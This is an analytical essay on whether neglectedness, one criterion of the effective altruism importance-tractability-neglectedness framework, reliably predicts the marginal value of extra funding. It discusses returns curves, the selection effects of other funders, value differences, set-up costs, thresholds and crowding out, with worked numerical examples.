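# Is neglectedness a reliable guide to where extra effort does the most good?

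## What does neglectedness measure, and why might it predict marginal value?

Neglectedness is one of three criteria in the ITN framework, which some donors, charities and career advisers use to compare the world's problems. A problem is neglected when few resources (money, people, attention) now go to it, and crowded when many do. The other two criteria are importance (how much good it would do to solve the whole problem) and tractability (how readily added resources solve part of it). Users of the framework want to know the marginal value of work on a problem, which is the good that one more dollar or one more worker would do, given the resources already going to it. They expect marginal value to be higher for neglected problems, other things equal.

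Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the framework in stages. Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, proposed that philanthropists list all the causes they might work on and choose by "potential impact" and "underinvestment by other philanthropists", which he believed no established philanthropist was doing. A year later, in *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell (2013) added tractability to the list. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, according to *ITN framework*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours brought that version to a wider public. Its *How to choose which world problem to focus on* tells readers to look for a problem that is big, neglected and solvable.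 GiveWell Labs grew into the funder now called Coefficient Giving, whose *Strategic Cause Selection* keeps the same three criteria but describes them as "proximate metrics" for cost-effectiveness.

Health economists can often compare existing treatments directly, using trial data to estimate years of healthy life per dollar. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* recommends doing the same wherever such data exist. They mostly don't exist for political advocacy or original research, so the framework uses stand-ins such as neglectedness in those cases.

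### Three meanings of the word

Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, treats neglectedness as a heuristic for how much impact a person could have in an area. He identifies at least three meanings of the word. It can mean that extra resources would let more promising interventions go ahead, or that you care about a cause much more than the rest of society does. It can also mean simply how many people or dollars the problem now gets. The first meaning is already close to an estimate of expected value, so its relevance needs no argument. Oesterheld points out that the other two matter only as proxies for the first, and that people rely on them because they are easier to measure.

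A disease can be neglected in dollars but in neither of the other senses. For example, everyone may dread it, but it may get little research money because nobody has an idea worth funding. The dollar-and-people sense is still the standard one. EA Forum's *Neglectedness* defines the term as "the amount of resources currently allocated to solving" a problem (strictly, that is crowdedness, and neglectedness is its inverse).

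Even counting the people who work on a problem involves choices. Few institutes study the causes of ageing directly, but 80,000 Hours thinks that most progress on ageing probably comes from biomedical research aimed at other things. It usually scores only direct effort, and lowers the problem's tractability score to account for indirect effort. A field with ten staff today and a thousand expected next year is also less neglected than it looks from current staffing. 80,000 Hours therefore advises looking at where resources are heading, though it has no general method for doing so. In a 2026 post, Donny Feng treats low expected future effort as a separate reason to favour neglected areas, because others are then unlikely to duplicate your work.

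### The formula

The quantitative version splits the good done by an extra dollar into three fractions:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The three fractions are, in order, importance, tractability (which 80,000 Hours calls "solvability") and neglectedness. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. Suppose a problem receives $10 million a year, solving it would save a million years of healthy life, and 1% more money would solve 0.05% of it. The extra 1% is $100,000, which would save 500 years of healthy life at $200 each.

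*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) replaced a qualitative score for tractability with a numerical one, the share of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Neglectedness is simpler. It is the proportional increase in resources from one more dollar, which is 1/R for a problem that receives R dollars. 80,000 Hours puts spending on global health at about $300 billion a year and spending against factory farming at under $100 million, so factory farming is more than a thousand times as neglected.

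A little calculus shows what the formula leaves open. Let p(R) be the share of the problem solved when total spending is R, and let I be the importance of the whole problem. Then

marginal value = I · p′(R)

where p′(R) is the slope of the curve at the present level of spending. Tractability in the 80,000 Hours sense is R · p′(R), neglectedness is 1/R, and multiplying them gives back the slope. This holds for a curve of any shape, and for that reason *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) calls the bare formula "assumption-free" and uninformative about the prospects for future work. A prediction appears only when somebody adds that tractability stays constant as spending rises. That addition is equivalent to saying that progress grows with the logarithm of spending.

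Two problems, A and B, have the same importance and the same curve, but A receives $10 million and B receives $1 billion. If p grows as R^a, the slope is proportional to R^(a−1), so an extra dollar does 100^(1−a) times as much in A as in B.

| Exponent a | Returns to spending | Good done by an extra dollar in A, compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | diminishing, nearly logarithmic | nearly 100 times |
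| 0.5 | diminishing | 10 times |
| 1 | constant | the same |
| 1.5 | increasing | one tenth |

A is a hundred times as neglected as B in every row, but tractability varies. It is 100^a times as high in B, because the same percentage increase is a far larger sum there. The heuristic depends on the shape of the returns curve, and someone who notes the funding gap and assumes equal tractability has assumed the shape in the top row, perhaps without noticing.

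Funders use different curves. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) treated returns to its own grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but used a gentler curve for GiveWell's spending. That curve is equivalent to a = 0.625, which shrinks A's advantage over B from 100 times to about 5.6 times.

The choice of curve can reverse a ranking. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis and, by Coefficient Giving's figures, gets about a hundred times the research money ($80 billion a year against $800 million). If we use deaths as a proxy for importance and assume the same curve for both diseases, logarithmic returns imply that the next research dollar does about twelve times as much good on tuberculosis. With GiveWell's curve (a = 0.625), it does more good on cancer. Nobody has shown that disease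 research follows GiveWell's curve, but the funding figures don't rule it out.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

The usual argument for diminishing returns is that people take the best opportunities first. Governments and large foundations already pay for mass immunisation of children, so a new donor to global health will probably have to fund something that does less good. This argument is plausible, and it shows that returns diminish, but not how quickly.

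In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt argues for a particular curve of diminishing returns by considering problems that are solved all at once when spending reaches some threshold. Developing an economical fusion reactor or finding a mathematical proof might be like this. The cost of giving a laptop to every child is easy to estimate, but we may not know the threshold for fusion even to the nearest power of ten. If we are that uncertain, the threshold is about as likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion, because each range is one doubling.

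Spread belief evenly in this way between a lowest plausible cost x and a highest plausible cost y, and the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Each doubling of spending adds the same chance of success but costs twice as much as the one before, so the chance that the next dollar solves the problem is proportional to 1/z. If the threshold for A and B could lie anywhere from $1 million to $1 trillion, each doubling adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of success. The next doubling costs $10 million for A and $1 billion for B, which again gives A a hundredfold advantage.

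If B has already received $1 billion without being solved, we have learnt that it has no cheap solution, so our remaining probability is spread over a narrower range of possible costs. Cotton-Barratt gives the corrected chance of success per dollar as 1/(z · ln(y/z)). On the same numbers, A's advantage drops from 100 times to 60 times, which is still large.

The smooth curve in this model shows expected progress. Actual progress comes in a sudden jump at an unknown level of spending, so the argument weakens as we learn more about where that jump is. Cotton-Barratt gives two examples. If the job includes a routine component of known cost, spending less than that cost achieves nothing. If a slow but certain method exists, the chance of success jumps when spending reaches the cost of that method.

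In a later post, Cotton-Barratt offered a different argument for whole fields, which contain many separate problems. He assumed that the difficulties of the problems are spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten, that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery dwarfs the others. The problems in each power of ten then offer about the same total benefit, but solving them takes ten times the resources needed for the power below. Returns are roughly logarithmic whether researchers choose the best problems first, choose the easiest first, or work on everything in parallel. The parallel case fits worst. In one of his simulations, with 100 problems, doubling the resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of only 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have cut it by a factor of 2. He also warns that the approximation can fail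 near the beginning or end of a field. This matters for neglectedness because the most neglected problems tend to be near the beginning. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) also found the pattern in drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research.

*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) extends the argument from chances to value. Cotton-Barratt reasons that spending a dollar on research this year instead of next adds a k/z chance of having the solution a year sooner. If having it a year sooner is worth B, the dollar is worth kB/z. B looks like importance, k like tractability and 1/z like neglectedness. He had not set out to reproduce the ITN framework, and he took the match as some evidence that the framework was robust. That evidence seems fairly weak, since the 1/z follows directly from the assumption about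 ignorance.

The same paper gives future effort a precise role. When other funders are also at work, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R(n) years, where R(n) is spending in the year n when the solution arrives. So if a problem gets $10 million today but will be getting $1 billion a year by the time somebody cracks it, an extra $10 million now brings the solution forward by less than four days. (This assumes that the others don't change their plans in response.)

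If returns are logarithmic, neglectedness explains much of why extra work does more good on some problems than on others. In Cotton-Barratt's model, k depends on the logarithm of how much work remains, so even a very bad guess about difficulty rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of about ten, unless the problem is impossible or clearly out of reach for now. Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) notes that the 80,000 Hours scoring tables let importance vary over eight powers of ten, neglectedness over six and tractability over four. Kwa thinks the range for tractability is closer to two or three powers of ten among the problems people choose to analyse.

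### Does the formula need a third factor?

Critics of the algebra point out that if the terms cancel, anyone who can fill in all three could have written down a cost-effectiveness estimate directly. Neglectedness looks especially dispensable if tractability means the share of a problem solved per extra dollar, which is closer to how people use the word. Importance times tractability then gives marginal value, and current funding is just one piece of evidence about tractability, alongside things like political opposition. A contributor to the EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* page calls neglectedness "just a heuristic for tractability" and says the formula breaks one hard question into two hard ones.

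The formula also fails for a problem that nobody works on. The first dollar is an infinite percentage increase, so neglectedness is infinite, tractability is zero, and their product is undefined. The failure comes from using percentages, and the slope p′(R) can still be well defined at zero. In practice, 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million is going to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

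80,000 Hours responds to the redundancy objection by saying that good done per dollar is hard to estimate directly, so it helps to estimate the parts separately. I think this is right for two of the parts.

 

Budgets for a disease and estimates of how much ill health it causes are both on record, and a reader can check each independently. Tractability is still guesswork. 80,000 Hours calls it typically the hardest factor to score, and it also depends on how returns change as resources are added.

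Estimating the parts separately can also mislead. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* illustrates this with a box that holds one of two puzzles, chosen by coin flip. One pays $1,000 but is practically impossible to solve in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is trivial. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about a half, so multiplying the averages values an hour's work at $250. The hour is worth only about a dollar, because the large prize and the good odds never occur in the same puzzle. Multiplying averages may also overvalue work on a big problem with a small budget, if the budget is small because others tried to solve the problem and gave up.

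## Is a neglected problem an opportunity or a warning?

A small budget can mean that funders tried a problem and gave up, or that they never noticed it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the EA Forum, builds a general argument on this ambiguity. For most of the argument, the post accepts that returns diminish and focuses on how other funders decide where their money goes.

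### The selection argument

If funders chose causes at random, their budgets would be unrelated to importance or tractability. Diminishing returns would then make neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal value, because the only systematic difference between crowded and neglected causes would be that funders had already taken more of the good opportunities in the crowded ones.

Suppose that every other funder is well informed, shares your values and tries to do the most good with each dollar. If an extra dollar did more good in cause A than in cause B, they would move money from B to A until the difference disappeared. An extra dollar would then do the same amount of good in every funded cause, whether the cause received $1 million or $1 billion. Unfunded causes would be worse, because otherwise somebody would have funded them. Neglectedness would therefore not help you choose among funded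 causes, and if you also considered unfunded causes, favoring the most neglected would lead you to worse ones. The choice between GiveWell's top charities may be close to this extreme.

Most choices fall in between. Other funders know something and share some of your values, so the causes they fund heavily tend to be better. Marginal value still rises with neglectedness, but more slowly than diminishing returns alone would imply.

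One defence of neglectedness is that the ITN framework never uses it alone. If two causes are equally important and tractable, extra money should do more good in the one with less funding. This holds when you know at least as much as the other funders. But if they might know something you don't, and they give more to one of two causes that look equal to you, that is evidence that the causes differ.

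The post includes a simple model of this. Let r be the money that others give to a cause, and let

impact = (P + u) · ln(r)

where P is the cause's importance and tractability as you perceive them, and u is the part you can't see, which averages zero. Marginal value is the slope, (P + u)/r, or (P + u) · n if we write n for neglectedness, 1/r. You know P and n but not u, so your best estimate is

expected marginal value = (P + E[u | n, P]) · n

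where E[u | n, P] is the average of u among causes with that neglectedness and that appearance. If others fund at random, this average is always zero and expected marginal value rises in proportion to n. If they can see part of u, it falls as n rises, which cancels some of the gain. It cancels all of the gain when they are fully informed and share your values.

The post doesn't put a size on the cancellation, but an invented example can. Write V for true importance and tractability (P + u above), so that marginal value is V/r. Ideal funders would make r proportional to V. Suppose that real funders do this imperfectly:

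log r = log V + noise

The noise covers ignorance, fashion and differences in values. If log V and the noise are independent and normally distributed, and one cause has a tenth of another's budget, part of the gap reflects a lower V and the rest is noise. The smaller budget then predicts a marginal value 10^(1−s) times as high, where s is the share of the variance in log r that comes from V.

| Share of the variance in log funding that comes from true value | Predicted marginal value at a tenth of the budget |
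|---|---|
| almost none | nearly 10 times |
| a quarter | 5.6 times |
| half (value and noise vary equally) | 3.2 times |
| three quarters | 1.8 times |
| all (no noise) | the same |

Comparing only causes that look alike to you helps, but doesn't restore the full factor of ten. In the middle row, suppose you can see half of the variance in log V. Among causes that match on that half, a third of the remaining variance in log funding comes from value you can't see, so a tenfold smaller budget predicts 4.6 times the marginal value. It's unclear which row is closest to real philanthropy.

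In the ITN formula, neglectedness is 1/R whatever other funders know, so if a small budget is a warning, the only way to account for it is to lower importance or tractability. The post's author noticed that 80,000 Hours gave nearly the same solvability score to every problem, which amounts to assuming a strong link between neglect and marginal value. The author would start by expecting neglected problems to be less solvable. On 80,000 Hours' scale, two points represent a factor of ten, so the middle row of the table would take one point off solvability for each tenfold drop in budget.

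### How efficient is philanthropy?

In an efficient financial market, traders spot opportunities for profit so quickly that outsiders can rarely beat them. In GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013), Karnofsky asked how far the same is true of opportunities to do good. He treated efficiency as a matter of degree. When he helped start GiveWell, he expected to find very little efficiency, because donors seemed to follow good stories rather than good ideas. By 2013 he had raised his estimate substantially, partly because of three causes that had looked neglected.

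The first was meta-research, which studies how to make research more reliable. In 2012 GiveWell found no major foundation working on it. After a closer look, it found several major funders specifically interested in it, as well as projects whose funders thought of themselves as supporting medicine or some other field.

Funders were spending tens of millions of dollars on detecting asteroids, and the expected number of deaths from impacts had already fallen to a fairly low level, even though the risk sounded far-fetched enough for everyone to ignore.

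Biological threats had attracted much more funding. When the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation started a biosecurity programme in 2000, the US government was, by the foundation's account, spending about $50 million on strictly biodefence work. The budget for 2010 was $1.09 billion, and the foundation closed its programme, crediting it with bringing attention to the issue. Karnofsky did not find that claim of credit compelling, but government funding had still grown.

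He concluded that it was hard to tell which areas lack money. One or two idiosyncratic funders can fill a gap, so even an abstract or strange cause can have plenty of support. Foundation staff often told GiveWell that they, too, were drawn to neglected areas.

These cases mainly show that people misjudge how much money a cause receives, a mistake that better counting can fix. They are weaker evidence for the selection argument. Learning that someone funds asteroid detection makes it slightly more likely that someone has looked at the causes nobody funds, but it doesn't show whether those causes are bad.

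Karnofsky also qualified his claim. He said that not all the good opportunities were taken, and he thought donors gave much of their money, without much consideration, to causes far worse than the best. Even if other donors had already funded the best $10 million of work in a promising cause, he thought the next $10 million might still do enormous good. He had also become more confident that very few philanthropists chose their causes strategically.

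In the comments, Brian Tomasik, an essayist on animal suffering, argued that charity could never be as efficient as finance because donors don't agree on what counts as good. Donors on opposite sides of abortion or gun control see each other's successes as failures. Few people care nearly as much about the suffering of insects as about that of large animals, so somebody who does should expect to find opportunities that others have passed over.

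Karnofsky agreed that the market looks less efficient to people with unusual values, but he didn't think introspection was a perfectly reliable guide to values. He thought that if you see a wonderful opportunity that everyone else ignores, and the only explanation is that your values are extremely different from theirs, you have a reason to doubt your values, though not an overwhelming one. Tomasik answered that some people don't care much how others feel. Karnofsky explained that he meant treating other people's views as evidence, not giving their feelings moral weight. Their views ended up fairly close, with Tomasik accepting that disagreement should influence you more if you think other people's values are meant to track the same thing as yours.

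### How much are unusual values worth?

80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), which EA Forum credits to the computer scientist Paul Christiano, offers a simple way to estimate the advantage your unusual values give you if you do keep them. If you care K times more than society about some outcome, and otherwise share its values, you should expect about K times the return from working on it.

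As in the selection argument, society keeps funding each cause until the next dollar there does no more good, by society's values, than a dollar spent elsewhere. Suppose it stops spending on hens when another dollar would spare one hen a year in a cage. Society must then value sparing a hen that year at about a dollar. If you value it at ten dollars, the next dollar spent on hens does ten dollars' worth of good by your values, while a dollar spent on anything else does one dollar's worth.

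This argument doesn't depend on the size of the budget or on how steeply returns diminish. Work against factory farming gets roughly a thousandth of the money that global health gets. Someone who cares ten times as much about farmed animals as society does, and equally about human health, should expect a tenfold advantage from working on factory farming. If society spends its money rationally, the thousandfold funding gap doesn't add to that advantage.

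That proviso is a big one. Christiano uses it to infer society's values from simple choices and applies them to obscure ones. For example, we can use what society pays elsewhere to protect property and save lives to estimate what it "should" pay to prevent a disaster that would do $1 billion of damage and kill a thousand people. If society pays far less than that, it is neglecting the disaster by its own standards, and working on prevention could return more than K.

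K also has to be measured against the donor who cares least about the cause but still thinks it worth funding. If a few devoted donors already support insect welfare for as long as they think it worthwhile, and you care about insects as much as they do, then K is 1 and your values give you no advantage.

Christiano makes an exception for options that society doesn't seriously consider. The result holds for projects that society is almost willing to fund, since these are nearly good enough by its standards and K times better by yours. A project that nobody has thought about could have any value, including an arbitrarily bad one. The calculation also fails for changes that society regards as neutral. If a regulation's costs and benefits roughly balance by society's values, nobody with those values will push for it, and somebody who cares more about the benefits appears to get an infinite return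 from doing so. Christiano thought the true advantage in such cases was at least K but couldn't say whether it was much more, because other people with similar values would probably be pushing for the same changes.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* proposes using this gap in values, which it calls "value conflict", to improve on plain neglectedness. You estimate how much of a cause's neglect comes from other people valuing it less than you do, and ignore the rest. In the model, expected marginal value rises with this predicted neglectedness as steeply as it would if funders chose at random. The derivation assumes that value conflict is unrelated to the unseen part of a cause's worth. Karnofsky's doubt about introspection bears on this assumption. If other people care less about insects because they have understood something you have missed, their indifference is evidence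 about the cause's worth.

### Why has nobody solved it already?

The selection argument and Christiano's result are both reasons to ask why a problem is neglected. 80,000 Hours says that neglectedness is a good proxy only when other people neglect the area "for bad reasons". It suggests asking why markets, governments and other people who want to do good wouldn't be expected to solve the problem.

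A common explanation for neglect is that the people or animals who would benefit have no money or votes. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts future generations and farmed animals in this group. Neglect was a sign of opportunity in the case of the global poor, who are a better test because we can measure the results of helping them. Rich-country health agencies will pay more than $1 million to save a life, while GiveWell has found charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000.

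Such neglect doesn't last forever, though. In the 2000s, wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa could have saved lives for roughly $300 each in today's money, according to the 80,000 Hours career guide. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, and similar organisations have since taken most of those opportunities. The children gained these powerful backers even though they had no more money or votes than before.

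A problem can also be neglected for reasons that don't imply that work on it is unpromising. Funders may stay away because it is new, controversial or hard to picture. People tend to buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, for example, when the risk is easier to picture. Academics may overlook questions that fall between two disciplines. According to the reference page *Market efficiency of philanthropy*, Christiano argued in 2013 that philanthropists neglect work that won't reliably look like a good idea in retrospect.

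In an essay on high-risk giving, Open Philanthropy cites the historian Jonathan Eig's account of how Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. It says the government and other funders stayed away because the pill was controversial. But we hear about the pill because it worked, and we hear much less about donors who backed ideas that were unpopular for good reason.

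Ageing is a more worrying case. Few institutes study its causes directly, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. These scientists have relevant knowledge and no obvious reason to undervalue a longer life, so their reluctance is evidence that progress would be difficult. 80,000 Hours counts this as a major reason against working on ageing now, but says the size of the problem could outweigh it.

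Several reasons often apply at once. Coefficient Giving's *A Quantitative Approach to Vaccine Funding* (2025) compared the research money for infectious diseases with the years of healthy life that each is likely to cost in 2050. HIV received about $84 for each year at stake, tuberculosis $32, syphilis $2 and hepatitis C less than $1. Group A streptococcus, the bacterium behind rheumatic heart disease, received about $1. The funder then looked for explanations:

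- Hepatitis C looked more neglected than it was. The data left out research aimed mainly at rich countries, where drug companies have invested heavily.
- Syphilis has a rapid test and an effective penicillin treatment, each costing less than a dollar, so funders have less reason to develop new treatments.
- Group A streptococcus has no vaccine, and Coefficient Giving found no scientific obstacle comparable to those facing an HIV vaccine. It judged a vaccine feasible.

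It made vaccine grants for all three, because there can be useful work left to do even when a gap is partly explained. It is too early to know from the grants whether its judgements were right. HIV doesn't fit the selection argument well, because it had the most money of the diseases compared even though developing a vaccine for it involves some of the hardest scientific problems.

Finding out why a problem is neglected takes expertise. Open Philanthropy warned that a funder who has only a superficial understanding and backs exciting projects that nobody else supports will be biased towards projects that others rejected "for good reasons". It recommended learning a field deeply, or building trust with someone who already had.

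Defenders of the heuristic reply that informed rejection is rare because most causes have received little scrutiny from funders. Unlike a low share price, which reflects the judgement of many analysts who have studied the company, a low charitable budget may not reflect anyone's judgement of the cause. Even a fairly high chance of informed rejection needn't be decisive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a neglected problem is worth ten times as much as the crowded alternative if nobody has examined it, and nothing if experts have examined and rejected it. The neglected problem is still the better choice unless the chance that experts rejected it is above 90%. If the initial advantage is only threefold, that limit falls to about 67%.

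Whether informed funders have already rejected a neglected option probably depends on whether you are comparing options within a cause or comparing whole causes. Karnofsky met many well-informed programme officers at large foundations, but almost nobody who compared causes across all of philanthropy. If malaria specialists don't fund a malaria treatment, they have probably considered it. A small budget for insect welfare is weaker evidence of informed rejection, because most of the people who could have funded it have never considered the question.

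## Do other people's efforts make yours worth less or more?

An extra dollar may achieve little in a cause because the work needs far more money than anyone has put in, even if nobody has ever examined the cause and rejected it. This depends on the returns curve and can happen even if everybody else's plans stay fixed. Other people may also change their plans because of yours, by joining in or by taking their money elsewhere.

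### Set-up costs

In *A cause can be too neglected*, the forum author saulius (2020) argues that neglectedness is a disadvantage as well as an advantage. Almost nobody worked on baitfish, fish stocking or the rodents that people feed to pet snakes, which saulius used to count as an advantage. But the first people to work on a problem have to learn everything from scratch, and probably have to found an organisation in which every employee is a beginner. Donors may never have heard of the problem. Someone who wants to support suicide hotlines, by contrast, can fund an existing one, and plenty of people already know how to run them.

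Suppose that a new cause costs $200,000 to set up and then spares one animal per dollar, while an established charity spares one for every two dollars. With $100,000, you could spare 50,000 animals through the charity and none through the new cause. With $1 million, you could spare 500,000 through the charity and 800,000 through the new cause. But if you divided the million equally among five such new causes, set-up costs would use up all the money and you would spare no animals.

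In the comments, MichaelStJules pointed out that the ITN formula already allows for this, because such a problem has low tractability when a small percentage increase in resources solves very little of it. He suggested calculating neglectedness for an investment of a particular size, because a large grant may cover the set-up costs when a small one can't. These suggestions keep the formula valid, but they don't justify the habit of favouring causes with small budgets. saulius agreed that the formula stays true by definition, but found it easier to think about new causes directly.

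Some set-up costs are lower than they look because expertise carries over from related causes. Animal advocates already lobby legislators and have an audience that cares about animals. saulius thinks their campaigns against companies would transfer less well because the baitfish and fish-stocking industries don't have public-facing companies whose customers care about animal welfare. The post calls set-up costs "only a minor argument" against starting on a new cause and says the value of learning how promising the cause is can outweigh them.

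In an interview, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), the philosopher Will MacAskill gave more weight to the early work of setting up a cause. He had noticed that people agree war between great powers is important but lose interest because they don't know what they would do about it. He took this as evidence that returns follow an S-curve, rising while people work out where they can contribute and falling later. Work on AI had already got through that early stage, which favoured it over causes that he thought might be just as important. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed that this was a reason to concentrate on fewer causes.

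Past spending on AI matters here only because it makes the next dollar more useful. It may still be worth paying the set-up costs for preventing war. MacAskill wanted significant research into other potential top causes, to decide what to concentrate on next, and Wiblin suggested that people who hadn't yet committed to a field were well placed to look into them.

### Work that pays off only at the end

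If a vaccine takes 1,000 researcher-years to develop and protects nobody until it is finished, all of those years are equally necessary, and it makes no sense to say that the early ones did more good than the late ones.

Neglectedness can still matter in this case, because an extra researcher-year brings the vaccine forward by about five weeks if ten people are working on it, but by only about four days if a hundred are. This assumes the ten will eventually finish. If they are likely to lose their funding halfway, the extra year will probably achieve nothing, and it would be better to join the hundred.

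### Thresholds

Political change often has a threshold, since a bill either passes or fails. Broi argues in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* that people who look for the best use of the next dollar may overlook political reforms with a threshold. He imagines two donors choosing between an ordinary charity and a reform that needs them both. If both give to the charity, they do 1 unit of good. If both back the reform, they do 2. If only one backs the reform, they do 0.6, all through the charity. If each considers only what their own money can do, both will choose the charity. They would do better to agree on the reform, and a single donor might do better to save up for it.

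We rarely know where a threshold is, though. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a parliament of 100, and a campaign can win over one member for each $1 million it spends. If exactly 40 members already support the bill, the first ten converts achieve nothing and the eleventh passes the bill. If the campaign instead knows only that it is between one and twenty votes short, with each number equally likely, each of the first twenty converts has a 5% chance of being the one who passes the bill. At the planning stage, every million up to the twentieth therefore has the same expected return.

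Broi suggests that each extra effort may be less likely than the last to trigger the change, so expected returns would diminish. That seems right for a campaign that might already be on the verge of winning. But if a campaign is fairly sure it is about ten votes short, the first few converts are very unlikely to matter, and the expected return from each convert rises until roughly the tenth. Uncertainty about how many votes are needed smooths the curve of expected returns but doesn't determine whether it rises or falls.

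Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise "myopic marginalism", the practice of assuming that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last one did. The assumption holds for bednets, because the next net protects about as many people as the previous one, but it fails for harmful customs that persist because everyone expects everyone else to follow them.

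Their main example is female genital mutilation. Where men refuse to marry women who haven't undergone it, a family that abandons the practice on its own harms its daughter's marriage prospects. If enough families abandon it, the disadvantage disappears and the others quickly follow. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended this way within a generation. An evaluator who measured the results of a campaign just before the tipping point would see no benefit, or even a loss.

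A water treatment plant is also useless until it is fully funded, but engineers can estimate its cost in advance. Nobody knows beforehand how many families have to refuse for footbinding to end. Past cases are little help because the number probably varies with local conditions, and there were no past cases of footbinding outside China. Côté and Steuwer conclude that the cost-effectiveness of such work is very hard to estimate, and that the work shouldn't be judged by a poor score on a test that can't detect this kind of success.

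Their argument rules out predicting future returns from past ones, but campaigners can sometimes still estimate the chance of reaching the threshold, as in elections. Shulman (2019), in *Some personal thoughts on EA and systemic change*, cites data suggesting that one extra vote in a US swing state has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and experiments suggesting that campaigns can gain a vote for a few hundred dollars. At $300 a vote, changing the result would cost about $3 billion in expectation. Campaigners against mutilation have far less data, so their estimates would be much rougher.

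Shulman also points out that small donors can take advantage of increasing returns by entering a lottery. If a thousand people each put in $1,000, the winner decides how to donate the whole million. Each person still has an expected $1,000 to give, but the winner has enough to pay set-up costs or attempt a large campaign.

### Are increasing returns common?

Feng thinks returns follow an S-curve in most real cases, including solar power and alternative proteins (such as plant-based and cultivated meat). Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, most of it into solar, yet solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. He argues that solar is at the start of its growth phase, in which each investment makes others more useful by supporting grid storage, charging stations and other connected industries. Donors guided by neglectedness would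 favour geothermal energy instead.

The 7% figure shows that plenty is left to build, but not that the next dollar does more than the one before. Solar panels do get cheaper as manufacturers build more of them. But on experience curves like this, costs typically fall by a similar percentage with each doubling of total production, and each doubling takes twice as much production as the previous one. Owen Cotton-Barratt counted such curves as evidence for logarithmic returns. Feng's point about connected industries might still hold, though he doesn't estimate how large the effect is.

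Alternative proteins are a more promising example. They have attracted venture capital and more than $2 billion in public funding that advocates helped to secure, so they look crowded beside campaigns for cage-free eggs. Feng says that companies and nonprofits agree that the industry hasn't reached its tipping point, and that money for larger factories could bring it closer. If so, ranking by neglectedness would steer donors away just before the money became most useful. But nobody knows how far off the tipping point is, and donors who give too early or too little may see no result.

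We have good reason to expect returns to diminish eventually. A donor might sometimes save a life for $100, but there can't be a trillion dollars' worth of such opportunities, because that would mean saving 10 billion people, more than are alive. And no one can reduce a risk below zero. But these limits apply to very large sums, and don't show that returns are already diminishing in a field with three employees.

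Research seems to offer more direct evidence. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But a chip now holds about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher adds over 50,000 times as many as before. Whether returns have fallen therefore depends on whether we count doublings or transistors, and the value to users probably lies somewhere between the two measures. For medical research, the natural unit is lives saved, and a slower percentage improvement doesn't by itself show that each researcher saves fewer lives.

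Economists have a further reason to expect diminishing returns in competitive markets. A firm with increasing returns can expand, cut its prices and take customers from its rivals until the advantage runs out. A charity with increasing returns may not grow this way, because its donors may not notice that it has become more cost-effective. Some charities may therefore stay too small for years, even though each extra dollar would do more good than the one before.

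### When others change their plans

Suppose you give $100 to a problem. If other donors respond by withdrawing $60, you have crowded them out and the problem gains only $40. If they respond by adding $50, you have crowded them in and the problem gains $150. But the donors who withdraw $60 can still use it elsewhere, and those who add $50 have to take it from some other use. The table shows the total good done, measured in dollars' worth of work on your problem, for different assumptions about how useful the other donors' money would be elsewhere.

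| Response of other donors | Gain to your problem | Total good if their money does nothing elsewhere | If it does half as much good elsewhere | If it does equal good elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw $60 | $40 | $40 | $70 | $100 |
| No change | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Add $50 | $150 | $150 | $125 | $100 |

If your contribution leads other funders to move their money to a problem where it does just as much good, crowding them out doesn't reduce your impact, and if their money does more good there, crowding them out increases it. So to estimate your counterfactual impact (the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened otherwise), you need to know where other people's money goes as well as how much of it moves.

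The same reasoning applies to jobs. If you take a post in a crowded field and the runner-up would have done it nearly as well, your direct contribution is the small difference between your work and theirs. You also free the runner-up to do something else, which could be worth more than that difference. In an empty field there may be no runner-up. But a field can have plenty of money and still lack people with a particular skill, so its budget is a poor guide to how replaceable a worker is.

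New money in an empty field is less likely to duplicate other people's work, and Feng argues that it may also attract attention and more donors. That would make neglectedness a better guide than the returns curve alone implies. This effect is hard to check because a field that grows after an early grant might have grown without it. The Sloan Foundation's credit for biosecurity funding, for example, is disputed. An early funder also has to make people care about something they have never heard of, a difficulty that saulius described.

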